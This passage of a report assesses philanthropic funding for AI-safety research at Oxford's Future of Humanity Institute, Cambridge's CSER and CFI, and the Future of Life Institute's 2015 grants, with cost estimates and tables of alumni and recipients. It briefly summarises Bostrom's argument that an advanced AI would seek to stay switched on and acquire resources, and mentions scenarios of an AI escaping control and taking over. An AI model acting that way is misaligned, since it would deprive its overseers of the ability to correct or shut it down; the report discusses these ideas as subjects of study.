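In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised up to £13.4 million over three years, about eight times as much. It aimed most of the money at parts of FHI that depended less on Bostrom: a two-year programme for young researchers under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, the biosecurity team and a new group on AI governance. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists $12.3 million as firm and the rest as conditional on successful hiring. The Oxford Martin School's announcement, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), uses a slightly earlier total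 and describes the award as the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history.

### What it cost

The known awards total about £23 million, more than two-thirds of it from the eight grants that Open Philanthropy lists. Conversions into pounds use rough exchange rates for the relevant years.

| Funder | Years | Award | In pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school, first grants | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | £1.3 million |
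| James Martin's school, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | £1.2 million |
| Private donors | To 2016 | Up to £1 million | £1 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | £0.9 million |
| FLI | 2015 | $1.8 million | £1.2 million |
| European Research Council | 2015 | €2 million | £1.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy | From 2016 | $20.4 million | £15.7 million |

The total leaves out the European Union's enhancement project, support from the Leverhulme Trust and small later gifts. But Sandberg reports that FHI left a large part of the 2018 award unspent, because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them altogether. He does not say how much was left, but if it was £3 million to £5 million, the institute cost between £18 million and £20 million.

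Nobody has published a yearly headcount either, so any estimate of the cost per researcher depends on guesses. FHI had four researchers in its early years, including Bostrom, and about 40 staff of all kinds at its peak just before the pandemic. If it had four researchers for the five years to 2010, ten for the next six years, 25 for the five years from 2017 and ten for the last two, the total is 20 + 60 + 125 + 20 = 225 researcher-years. Dividing £19 million by 225 gives about £84,000 per researcher-year, including administrators, offices and conferences. If the true total was between 150 and 300, the cost was between £63,000 and £127,000. Even the higher figure is well below the $300,000 a year that AI Impacts assumed for a safety researcher in industry.

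Not all of this went to AI safety. FHI also worked on pandemics, moral philosophy and the search for extraterrestrial life, among other things.

### Two books, a survey and a report on misuse

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence*. In it he argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, however pointless or harmful, and that most goals would lead it to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. MIRI's writers had already argued much of this, but Bostrom, an Oxford professor, set it out systematically in a book published by a university press.

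The book became a New York Times bestseller and impressed several people who ran or would later run AI companies. Its reception also helped change Karnofsky's mind about AI risk. FHI had received roughly £4 million by then, very little of it from donors mainly interested in AI. Martin's money, like the early gifts to MIRI, would have been worthwhile even if it only started the discussion of AI risk slightly sooner.

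FHI also helped establish the practice of asking AI researchers for forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe, Owain Evans and two colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About a fifth of those invited, 352 people, replied, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by about 2061. The team also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, but the combined answer was more than seventy years later. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

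The survey, released in 2017, gave journalists and officials something to cite other than the opinions of people already worried about AI. But it was a poor forecast, and Sandberg sees good reason to doubt that such surveys are accurate. When Grace and others repeated the survey in 2023, the 50% date had moved to 2047.

In February 2017 FHI and its two sister centres at Cambridge held a workshop on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. A year later Miles Brundage of FHI and 25 co-authors from universities, companies and campaign groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, for example by letting a fraudster send thousands of people personalised emails that each used to take hours of research. They also thought it would make some new attacks practical, such as coordinated swarms of drones, and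 make attackers harder to identify. They warned too about faked video and automated propaganda.

The report's main recommendation for researchers was to think about misuse before publishing. It suggested borrowing from computer security, where people who discover a flaw often tell the software's maker privately before announcing it. In February 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Brundage and another of the report's authors worked at OpenAI by then, so the report may well have influenced the decision. But OpenAI's staff might have come to the same view without it, and FHI shares the credit with more than a dozen other institutions.

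In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He thought AI was the largest single source of risk, at one in ten, and presented these numbers as rough personal judgements. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations in 2021, and Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office. He and other FHI staff also co-wrote a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a government minister praised. Ord had more access to politicians than most philosophers get, but it is hard to identify a law or a budget that the book changed.

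Three of these four works appeared before Open Philanthropy's largest grant, in 2018, and Ord had been at FHI for years when he finished the fourth. The grant therefore has to be judged mainly by the people and research groups it supported.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI and other alumni

The Governance of AI Program was the most successful of those groups. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, came to FHI in 2017 to start it, partly with Open Philanthropy's first large grant. His 2018 research agenda gave the new field a list of questions, such as how to stop competing countries from cutting corners on safety. That year Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral student, published a study of China's AI strategy and judged China to be well behind the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share any enormous profits.

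The programme grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It has since trained many newcomers through its fellowships and published widely read proposals for regulation. In 2023, for instance, its researchers helped write a paper arguing that governments should set safety standards for the most capable AI models and perhaps license their developers.

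Other alumni went to AI companies, governments and new nonprofits. Positions listed below without an end date were current in 2025, but people in this field change jobs often.

| Name | Work at FHI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founded the AI governance programme | Google DeepMind, since 2021 |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | Director of GovAI |
| Jade Leung | AI governance | OpenAI; then Britain's AI Security Institute |
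| Miles Brundage | Malicious-use report | OpenAI, 2018–2024; then founded a nonprofit on outside audits of AI companies |
| Owain Evans | Alignment; the 2017 survey | Director of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley |
| Jan Leike | Alignment | DeepMind; OpenAI; Anthropic, since 2024 |
| Jason Matheny | Early research on catastrophic risks | First director of CSET; head of the RAND Corporation |
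| Stuart Armstrong | Alignment | Co-founder of an AI safety start-up |
| Toby Ord | *The Precipice* | AI governance research in Oxford |
| Anders Sandberg | Existential risk, the far future | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm |

The list is impressive for an institute of its size, but FHI did not create all these careers. Bostrom and Sandberg had belonged to an online group that discussed such subjects in the 1990s. Leike had just finished a doctorate on the theory of general AI, and Brundage was already studying AI policy. Ord is a better example of someone who changed direction, since his earlier concern was global poverty.

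There are no data on how many alumni would have entered the field without FHI. A reasonable guess is three-quarters of the senior researchers and half of the junior ones, many of whom had few other places to try such work. Ough counts "dozens" of alumni in leading AI companies, think tanks and government. If there are 50, and half would have done similar work anyway, FHI added 25 people at about £760,000 each. If three-quarters would have done so, the cost doubles to about £1.5 million each. Both figures understate FHI's efficiency, because the budget also paid for research. They also leave out people who would have entered the field eventually but did so sooner because of FHI.

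### Why Oxford closed it

Relations with the faculty had been poor for years. Carrick Flynn, who helped to run the institute, once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into its account after both the donor and the university had approved it. According to FHI staff, relations worsened after a new chair took over the faculty in 2018. In late 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising, with occasional negotiated exceptions. Senior researchers left, along with most of the junior ones, and by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

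In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". In a longer, more self-critical account, Sandberg writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept the informal habits of a tiny group after it had outgrown them.

Some former colleagues blame Bostrom more directly. When Pablo (2024) posted *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, Flynn wrote that Oxford had killed FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed the institute in its earlier years, replied that both sides had contributed to the breakdown, and that Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was probably the largest cause. Cotton-Barratt had made a similar complaint when he resigned in August 2021, writing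 to Bostrom and the staff that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it had set the institute back by about a year.

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI, beyond a public statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and made the decision after doing so. It thanked the institute for an important contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom says Oxford privately told him it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The former faculty chair declined to speak to Ough.

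Still, much of the faculty's case can be reconstructed. FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world, wherever they appeared. A small administrative office had to process dozens of short contracts for people who often ignored its rules, such as by travelling without risk assessments. Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of his account, that FHI once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card and left the faculty to pay the bill. (The magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy.) Each of these complaints is minor, but together they make Oxford's stated reason believable.

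Hostility to the subject is a less likely explanation. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre with similar interests, outlived FHI in the same faculty, and Oxford announced a new laboratory there to study AI and human flourishing within four months of FHI's closure.

The freeze began more than two years before a 1996 email by Bostrom became public, so the email cannot have caused it, although many people assumed the email was the real reason for the closure. In it, Bostrom told a mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the claim. In January 2023, when he learned that a critic was about to publish the email, he published it himself, apologized and called it disgusting. Several people at FHI thought his apology made things worse. Oxford suspended him, then told him in August 2023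 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. By his account, the university also said that the email had played no part in the closure. But the suspension left FHI without its director for months when it most needed someone to negotiate for it.

### The charge of insularity

Some critics object to FHI's research as well as its management. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the work was low quality and perhaps even harmful. She thought FHI should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce the risks from AI, pandemics and climate change, instead of treating these risks as separate. She also thought Bostrom led the institute autocratically and so overrode signs that it was in trouble. Seth Baum, who runs a rival institute, thinks the scenario of a single AI escaping and taking over the world is outdated, although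 he credits FHI with far more serious research than most famous commentators on human extinction.

The way FHI operated could make it inward-looking. It gave little weight to credentials or mainstream acceptance, and it hired people on two- or three-year contracts, only about 30% of which it extended. Sandberg defends this as a way to take chances on unusual people. The philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that it also keeps out established academics, who will seldom give up a permanent job for a temporary one. At a 2019 staff brainstorming session on what might destroy FHI, someone suggested that too much of its research stayed in private documents, and several warnings were about administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

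Sandberg partly accepts the criticism. In personal reflections after the closure, he wrote that FHI's shared picture of the world and the future may have needed more constant challenge. Some of that challenge did come from within FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a senior researcher there, argued that companies would have little need for a single AI with goals of its own, because they could build many specialised services instead. Karnofsky had suggested something similar in his debate with MIRI.

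### What a funder could have done differently

The closure does not make the grants a failure. By April 2024, GovAI had been independent for three years, most of the researchers had found other jobs in the field, and companies and governments were studying questions that FHI had pursued almost alone. Ough believes that AI governance would have developed without FHI, but more slowly and with fewer trained people. That seems right, although nobody knows how long the delay would have been.

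Martin's gift was a hit. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant probably was too, since it helped to start GovAI for less than £2 million. The 2018 award is harder to judge. It supported GovAI's growth and gave young researchers two years to find a direction, but much of the money achieved nothing because FHI could not spend it. The award was a hit only if the work of GovAI and the scholars was worth several million pounds more than what they would have done elsewhere. It probably was, but by a smaller margin than if FHI had gone ahead with the hiring.

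Open Philanthropy protected itself by making part of the award conditional on hiring. It could also have asked the faculty beforehand how many people it could employ, or paid for administrators to handle the hiring. It later gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through a charity outside the university. Open Philanthropy could also have asked Bostrom to hand the management to someone else, an idea that FHI's senior staff discussed only after the crisis had begun. Instead, at FHI's request, it asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that the university reacted badly.

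The more radical option was to house the work outside Oxford. A nonprofit could have hired software engineers in a few days, whereas FHI had to give up expanding a Covid-19 forecasting project because Oxford could not easily accept the grant to pay for them. But by leaving too early, FHI would have lost the doctoral students and access to European research money that Oxford gave it, along with a reputation it could not have earned alone in 2005. Bostrom's book might have been received much less warmly if he had written it at an unknown charity.

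By 2018 that protection mattered less, because the subject had become respectable and Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for most of it. A funder could then have set up an independent organisation beside FHI, let teams move to it gradually, and kept a small group of philosophers in the university. GovAI's departure showed that a team could leave Oxford and do well. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. Yet in 2021, with the freeze in place and much of the 2018 award unspent, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million for FHI's young researchers. According to Good Ventures, it sent the money through the university.

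## Cambridge's two centres: existential risk from 2012 and the future of intelligence from 2016

Cambridge has two research centres that grew out of many of the same concerns as FHI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which dates from 2012, studies several threats to humanity's survival, including AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in 2016, studies only AI, but covers topics from autonomous weapons to the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Both were still open in 2026.

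### How CSER began

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge, where he introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society who had long warned about the dangers of new technology, especially biotechnology. The three founded CSER in 2012.

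Price had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn. He was concerned because human intelligence evolved under biological limits that machines don't face. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on a modest amount of food. Without those limits, machines might one day control their surroundings far better than people do, and Price saw no good reason to be confident that people would fare well if that happened. Other academics he met feared different technologies, including a Cambridge zoologist who was most worried about engineered bacteria and found the danger from AI rather far-fetched.

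CSER therefore covered all catastrophic risks from human technology from the start. Its founders wanted different things from it. In the centre's *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), Tallinn recalled three visions: a centre with strong links to the British government, one that would raise the subject's impact in the world, and one that would do deep academic research.

Tallinn provided seed money for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's announcement at the time, Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, a New York investor, then paid for a year of workshops, publicity, fundraising and grant-writing. An application to the European Research Council ranked highly but failed in the final round. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which supports research on large scientific and philosophical questions, later funded a project called *Managing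 Extreme Technological Risk*, which covered biological and environmental dangers as well as AI. Tallinn's support probably continued through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given CSER more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on the centre.

### Leverhulme's £10 million

The Leverhulme Trust had invited universities to propose new centres based on "bold, disruptive thinking". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had moved from managing FHI to running CSER, developed Cambridge's proposal. In December 2015 the trust awarded it £10 million over ten years. Price became director of the new centre, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. The partners were Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, where the trust also helped fund CHAI.

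Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that the safe long-term development of AI would be at the core of CFI, but that its remit would be broader than CSER's work on AI, which focused on catastrophe and superintelligence. He expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral jobs, and hoped that ten years of secure funding would persuade talented people that they could make a career in the field.

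Nearly all of what CFI spent on AI safety was new money for the field. Leverhulme funds research in every discipline, so if Cambridge's bid had failed, the £10 million would probably have gone to an unrelated subject. If Open Philanthropy had turned down FHI, by contrast, it could have given the money to another group working on AI risk.

CSER's first donors deserve some of the credit, since they had paid for the kind of fundraising that produced the bid. The size of Tallinn's initial gift is not on record, but if the early donors gave £500,000 between them, the Leverhulme grant alone was twenty times as large.

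### How much of the work concerned advanced AI

Much of CFI's work had little to do with catastrophic risk. A few years after the centre opened, Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* described ten projects. Some were technical, such as aligning AI with human values or making its decisions fair and understandable. Others belonged to philosophy, the social sciences or the humanities, including one on AI and democracy. One team won a separate Templeton grant to study how different cultures imagine intelligent machines. A later page for donors, the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, adds feminist AI, consciousness and AI's effects on the natural environment.

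Neither centre appears to have published a breakdown of its spending by subject. If a fifth to two-fifths of the Leverhulme money went to the risks of advanced AI, that would be £2 million to £4 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy promised FHI several times as much in a single award, though that money also covered pandemics and other subjects.

Nearly all of CSER's research concerned catastrophes, but AI shared the budget with biology, climate change and other dangers. A reasonable guess for AI's share is a third. When the founders and staff marked the tenth anniversary of the taxi ride, they chose biological risks and climate change as the two subjects to discuss in detail.

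### Testing machines like animals

CFI's most distinctive research compares the abilities of animals and machines. Because a crow can't say what it knows, psychologists give it tasks it will solve only if it understands something specific, such as that food still exists after rolling behind a screen. AI researchers had a similar problem. Their systems could beat champions at a single game, but that success showed little about how a system would cope with a new one.

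Animal-AI, which researchers at Imperial, Cambridge and Valencia released in 2019, recreates animal experiments in a simulated three-dimensional world. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system controlling a small round animal in a square arena forty times as wide as the animal. Green and yellow balls are rewards, while red balls and red patches of floor are punishments. The score starts at zero and falls by 1/T at each step of a task lasting T steps, so an animal that never finds anything finishes on −1. To pass, the system must reach a score set in advance for that task.

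The full set has 300 tests, each in three versions, spread over ten levels. In the first few levels, an animal must find food in the open, choose the better of two rewards and get around walls. In later tests, the lights go out for part of the time, the food is hidden while the animal watches, or the animal must use a block as a tool. In one, pushing the left-hand block releases the food safely, but pushing the right-hand one knocks it onto a red patch.

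More than 60 teams and individuals entered a competition in 2019. They could train their systems in the arena but did not see the tests beforehand, so a system could not succeed by memorising the answers. Researchers later gave 40 of the tests to 59 children aged six to ten. The children did much better overall than the two best entries, although those entries were better at finding food in the open and about as good at choosing between rewards. Tests involving hidden objects, quantities, and cause and effect were hard for both the children and the AI systems. *Articulated Animal AI*, which in 2024 introduced a related environment for an animal with limbs, calls the competition results disappointing.

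Voudouris and colleagues then tried Dreamer-v3, one of the best general learning systems of 2023. They let it practise on one version of every test, a third of the set, yet it would have finished only 25th of 64 in the competition, two places ahead of a simple program with hand-written rules, which would have come 27th.

Language models did no better at first. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro steer the animal with written commands such as "turn 90 degrees" and "go forward ten steps". The models passed some of the easiest tests and almost none of the harder ones, and the children did better on every level. Showing the models an example of a solved task made no consistent difference.

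The comparison with the children was not entirely fair. A model saw one still picture after each set of commands, so it could turn past the food without seeing it, and it could send at most 30 sets of commands per test. Children saw continuous motion and could correct their course at any moment. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty with steering may have hidden what the models understood. These models are also more than two years old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

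The tests are more useful as a method than as a ranking. They separate abilities that an overall score would combine. Safety testers need something similar, because a developer has to know where a system will fail before people rely on it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) develops this approach for general-purpose AI. It rates how much of each general ability a task requires and how much a model has, then uses the ratings to predict whether the model will succeed at tasks it hasn't tried.

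CFI shares credit for Animal-AI with several other funders, including the European Union, DARPA (the American military research agency) and the British research council for the social sciences.

### Teaching, policy advice and careers

CFI also set up the first British master's degree in the ethics of AI, according to ITV News' *University of Cambridge launches AI research centre to ensure technology benefits humanity* (2023). It now also runs an MPhil, a one-year research degree. Teaching brought CFI income that did not depend on donors and gave Cambridge a reason to create lectureships in the subject.

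Evidence of influence on governments is more mixed. Researchers from both centres contributed to the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. In its anniversary account, CSER reported substantial contributions to policy on AI and climate change, but it did not name a law or budget that had changed as a result. It noted that the chair of its management committee, the economist Partha Dasgupta, had written the British government's review of the economics of biodiversity. The review was important, but it was not about AI, and Dasgupta might well have written it without CSER. In its donor appeal, *Support us*, CSER also claims some influence on Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change.

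The clearest sign of the centres' standing in AI policy came in 2026, when CFI members joined the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act. The panel can have up to 60 independent experts, who advise the officials enforcing the law and can warn them about dangerous general-purpose models. When it began work in June, it included three current CFI members and two former ones, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the centres' parent body at Cambridge. Two of the current members, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, work on measuring what AI systems can do. The European Commission lists the third, Ó hÉigeartaigh, as the panel's chair. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, and about AI that improves itself.

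Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked on such questions at Oxford and Cambridge for more than a decade before officials needed advice on them. Long-term funding is meant to make such careers possible. But panel members serve as individuals, and he might have reached the same position from another university.

Most of the other recorded career moves were within academia. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says its former staff have found posts at places including Toronto, Glasgow, Oxford and the London School of Economics. But Matthew Crosby, who helped create Animal-AI at Imperial, joined DeepMind.

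### After the Leverhulme grant

CFI opened in October 2016, so its ten-year grant was due to run out around October 2026. Cambridge began to prepare for this in November 2023, when it brought CFI, CSER and a newer centre for "human-inspired" AI together in the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute's *Academic staff* page listed 27 people in 2026, including several assistant professors at CFI. Stephen Cave, CFI's academic director, also helps to run the institute. Rachel Adams, who founded a research centre on AI governance, manages CFI day to day.

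Neither Leverhulme nor Cambridge appears to have announced a replacement grant of similar size. CFI is asking for donations, and Cambridge's advertisement for an executive director to start in January 2026 listed fundraising and a growing set of teaching programmes among the duties. Imperial and Berkeley remain partners, but Oxford is no longer listed. The teaching posts should keep CFI open, though it may do less research.

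Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur and friend of Rees, gave CSER a more permanent source of money by endowing a professorship of global risk with several million dollars. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees calls the gift a step towards making the centre permanent. But one endowed chair does not pay for a whole research group, and CSER's director, the political scientist S.M. Amadae, is looking for more gifts of that size.

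### Whether breadth diluted the work

A donor who cares mainly about catastrophic risk has reason to be disappointed with this record. Many people were already studying fairness, democracy and climate change, but hardly anyone was working on alignment in 2016, so an extra researcher would probably have made more difference there. Neither centre has produced anything as influential in AI safety as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, or a group as influential in AI governance as GovAI.

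CSER's founders would answer that the subject needed respectability first. In 2011 Tallinn listed the field's three problems as reputation, money and talent. Lalitha Sundaram, a biologist and one of CSER's first researchers, remembered magazine articles in her first week about "supermen saving the world". She worried that people would dismiss the centre as doom-mongering or a vanity project. By 2021 she thought the field had become much more serious, and Tallinn gave some of the credit to having the words "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in one centre's name.

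This answer is only partly convincing. Bostrom's book had already made AI risk respectable among many researchers before CFI opened, and Rees thought that Covid-19 had helped people take global risks seriously. But breadth probably did help win the money, because Leverhulme and Templeton are general research funders, and a narrow proposal about superintelligence would have been harder to sell to them in 2015. If so, the work on democracy and culture took little away from AI safety, because the alternative was a much smaller grant or none.

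Their breadth also made the centres easier for a university to keep. FHI was more focused and had more influence on AI safety, but it fell out with its faculty and closed, while the Cambridge centres gained students, lectureships and an endowed chair.

Tallinn's seed money was probably a success, since a small gift started one lasting centre and helped to create another. The Leverhulme grant is less clearly a success. It did well as a grant for the academic study of AI, since it paid for original research and a degree course, and CFI has lasted the full ten years. But its value as AI safety spending depends heavily on whether better tests of AI systems and the EU panel's advice prevent serious harm, and the panel has been working only since June.

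## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research programme

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the first open competition for research grants in AI safety. It divided the money among 37 teams, most of them led by academics who had never studied the dangers of advanced AI. The total was smaller than the £10 million that the Leverhulme Trust put into a single centre later that year.

### From Puerto Rico to Musk's gift

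Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn and three others. In January 2015 they held a three-day conference in Puerto Rico for 79 people, including AI researchers from universities and companies. Tallinn paid for it. According to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI spent $2.9 million that year, of which 5%, or about $145,000, went on conferences, mostly the Puerto Rico meeting.

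FLI then published a list of research priorities and an open letter whose signatories called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The letter was mildly worded and did not mention human extinction, so it was easy to sign. The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and by the end of the year it had more than 8,600 signatures.

Musk had attended the conference (CSER, 2015), and on 15 January he promised FLI $10 million for research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Revathi Kumar, 2015) reproduces the press release in which he explained his gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The researchers' agreement therefore came before the money, which matters for any claim that the grants made the subject respectable. Musk co-founded OpenAI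 that December.

### How FLI chose the winners

FLI received nearly 300 applications. In *AI grant results*, Tegmark (2015) reported that expert reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by mid-May. At the end of June, a panel chose 37 winners, about one in eight applicants and half of the finalists.

Musk's money for this round was capped at $6 million, which FLI had to spend in three equal yearly parts. This made short projects awkward to fund, because a one-year project drew only on the first year's $2 million. If the panel chose any such project, some of the later money would go unused.

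Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start. In May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, and it eventually gave $1,186,000. Its staff thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could pay for, and their own money did not have to follow the three-year pattern. They also worried that talented academics would lose interest in AI safety if FLI turned down their first serious attempt at it.

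Open Philanthropy's money gave it some influence over which proposals won awards. Dario Amodei, one of its advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals. Ten advanced and four won awards. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year rule.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 projects would have missed the funding cut-off without its money. Six of these had gone fairly well in their first year. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time. Open Philanthropy thought it had probably contributed little to the programme's wider effects, because Musk's round would have gone ahead anyway.

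The competition also put off some good applicants. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several considered withdrawing because the application was long and the award likely to be small. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why so few of the winning projects involved deep learning. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks, that of Fuxin Li's project at Georgia Tech, which received $121,642 to study how to predict when such a network will be wrong. This gap was the programme's main weakness, because deep learning later produced most of the major advances in AI.

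### Where the money went

FLI's published totals for the round range from $6.5 million in its current summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, to $7.1 million in its annual report. The 37 awards listed in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. They ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million, with a median of $125,000. The grouping below is approximate because several projects fit more than one subject.

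| Subject | Awards | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, verification and explanation of AI systems | 9 | $1.56 million | 23% |
| Human preferences, oversight and machine ethics | 8 | $1.41 million | 21% |
| Control of self-modifying or interacting systems | 6 | $0.83 million | 12% |
| Strategy, forecasting, law, economics and weapons | 10 | $2.45 million | 37% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

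Technical research received a little over half of the money. Nick Bostrom's strategy centre received $1.5 million, more than four times as much as any other project.

Universities and one Swiss laboratory won 30 of the awards and nearly 90% of the money. About $2.5 million went to ten people or groups, such as FHI and MIRI, who already worked on the long-term risks of AI or were close to those who did. The other 27 projects, most of them led by newcomers, received $4.2 million. Open Philanthropy was surprised by how cheap many projects were. Three-year projects often received about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

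### What became of the winners

The table follows twelve recipients. Later positions were current in 2025 unless it gives another date.

| Recipient | Award | Main result or use | Still working on AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for research on AI strategy and policy | Yes; he still writes about advanced AI, though FHI has closed |
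| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Early work on machines that learn a person's goals while helping | Yes; he founded CHAI in 2016 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | A way to trace an AI system's prediction to particular training examples | Partly; he leads work on testing and comparing language models |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | $250,000 | Probability calculations with guaranteed accuracy | Mostly not; he co-founded a company that builds language models |
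| MIRI (Benya Fallenstein) | $250,000 | Agent foundations, in the period that produced logical induction | Yes, but MIRI now works mainly on policy |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | A way to infer the preferences of biased or ill-informed people | Yes; he directs a safety research group |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Methods for recognising inputs unlike any in the training data | Partly; his interest is mainly in reliability |
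| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Robots that describe in words the route they took | Mostly not; she went to JPMorgan in 2018 to lead its AI research |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | $88,050 | A summer school in reasoning for gifted teenagers | Yes; he is a professor at Berkeley and co-founded a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Proposals for AI that does what a human overseer would have chosen | Yes; he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 and joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 |
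| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | $49,310 | Comparisons of brains with computers, and a history of sudden technological jumps | Yes; she went on to run large surveys of AI researchers |
| Bart Selman, Cornell | $24,950 | A small study of what the theory of computation implies about AI's progress beyond human level | Mostly not |

The smallest awards paid for very little research time. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected FLI's money and a small FHI grant to cover one part-time researcher until September 2016.

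Of the people in the table, Russell, Bostrom, Evans, Christiano, Grace and Steinhardt have most clearly stayed in AI safety. All of them were interested in it before they applied, so FLI can take credit for helping them but not for recruiting them. Among the computer scientists who were newer to the subject, Liang moved furthest towards it, but he also had another route into the field through Steinhardt, his doctoral student.

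Liang's award probably led to the programme's most widely used result. In 2017 he and his student Pang Wei Koh adapted influence functions, an old statistical technique, to modern machine learning. The method estimates, without retraining the system, how a prediction would change if one example were removed from the training data. If a system mistakes a photograph of a dog for a fish, for example, the method can rank the training pictures by how much each contributed to the mistake, and the highest-ranked may turn out to be mislabelled.

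Liang said in an interview on FLI's page about his project that he hoped this way of examining models would become a standard tool (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a version of it to find which training documents had most affected a given answer from a large language model. The estimates can be unreliable for deep networks because the mathematics behind them assumes a simpler kind of model.

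### Learning what people want from imperfect choices

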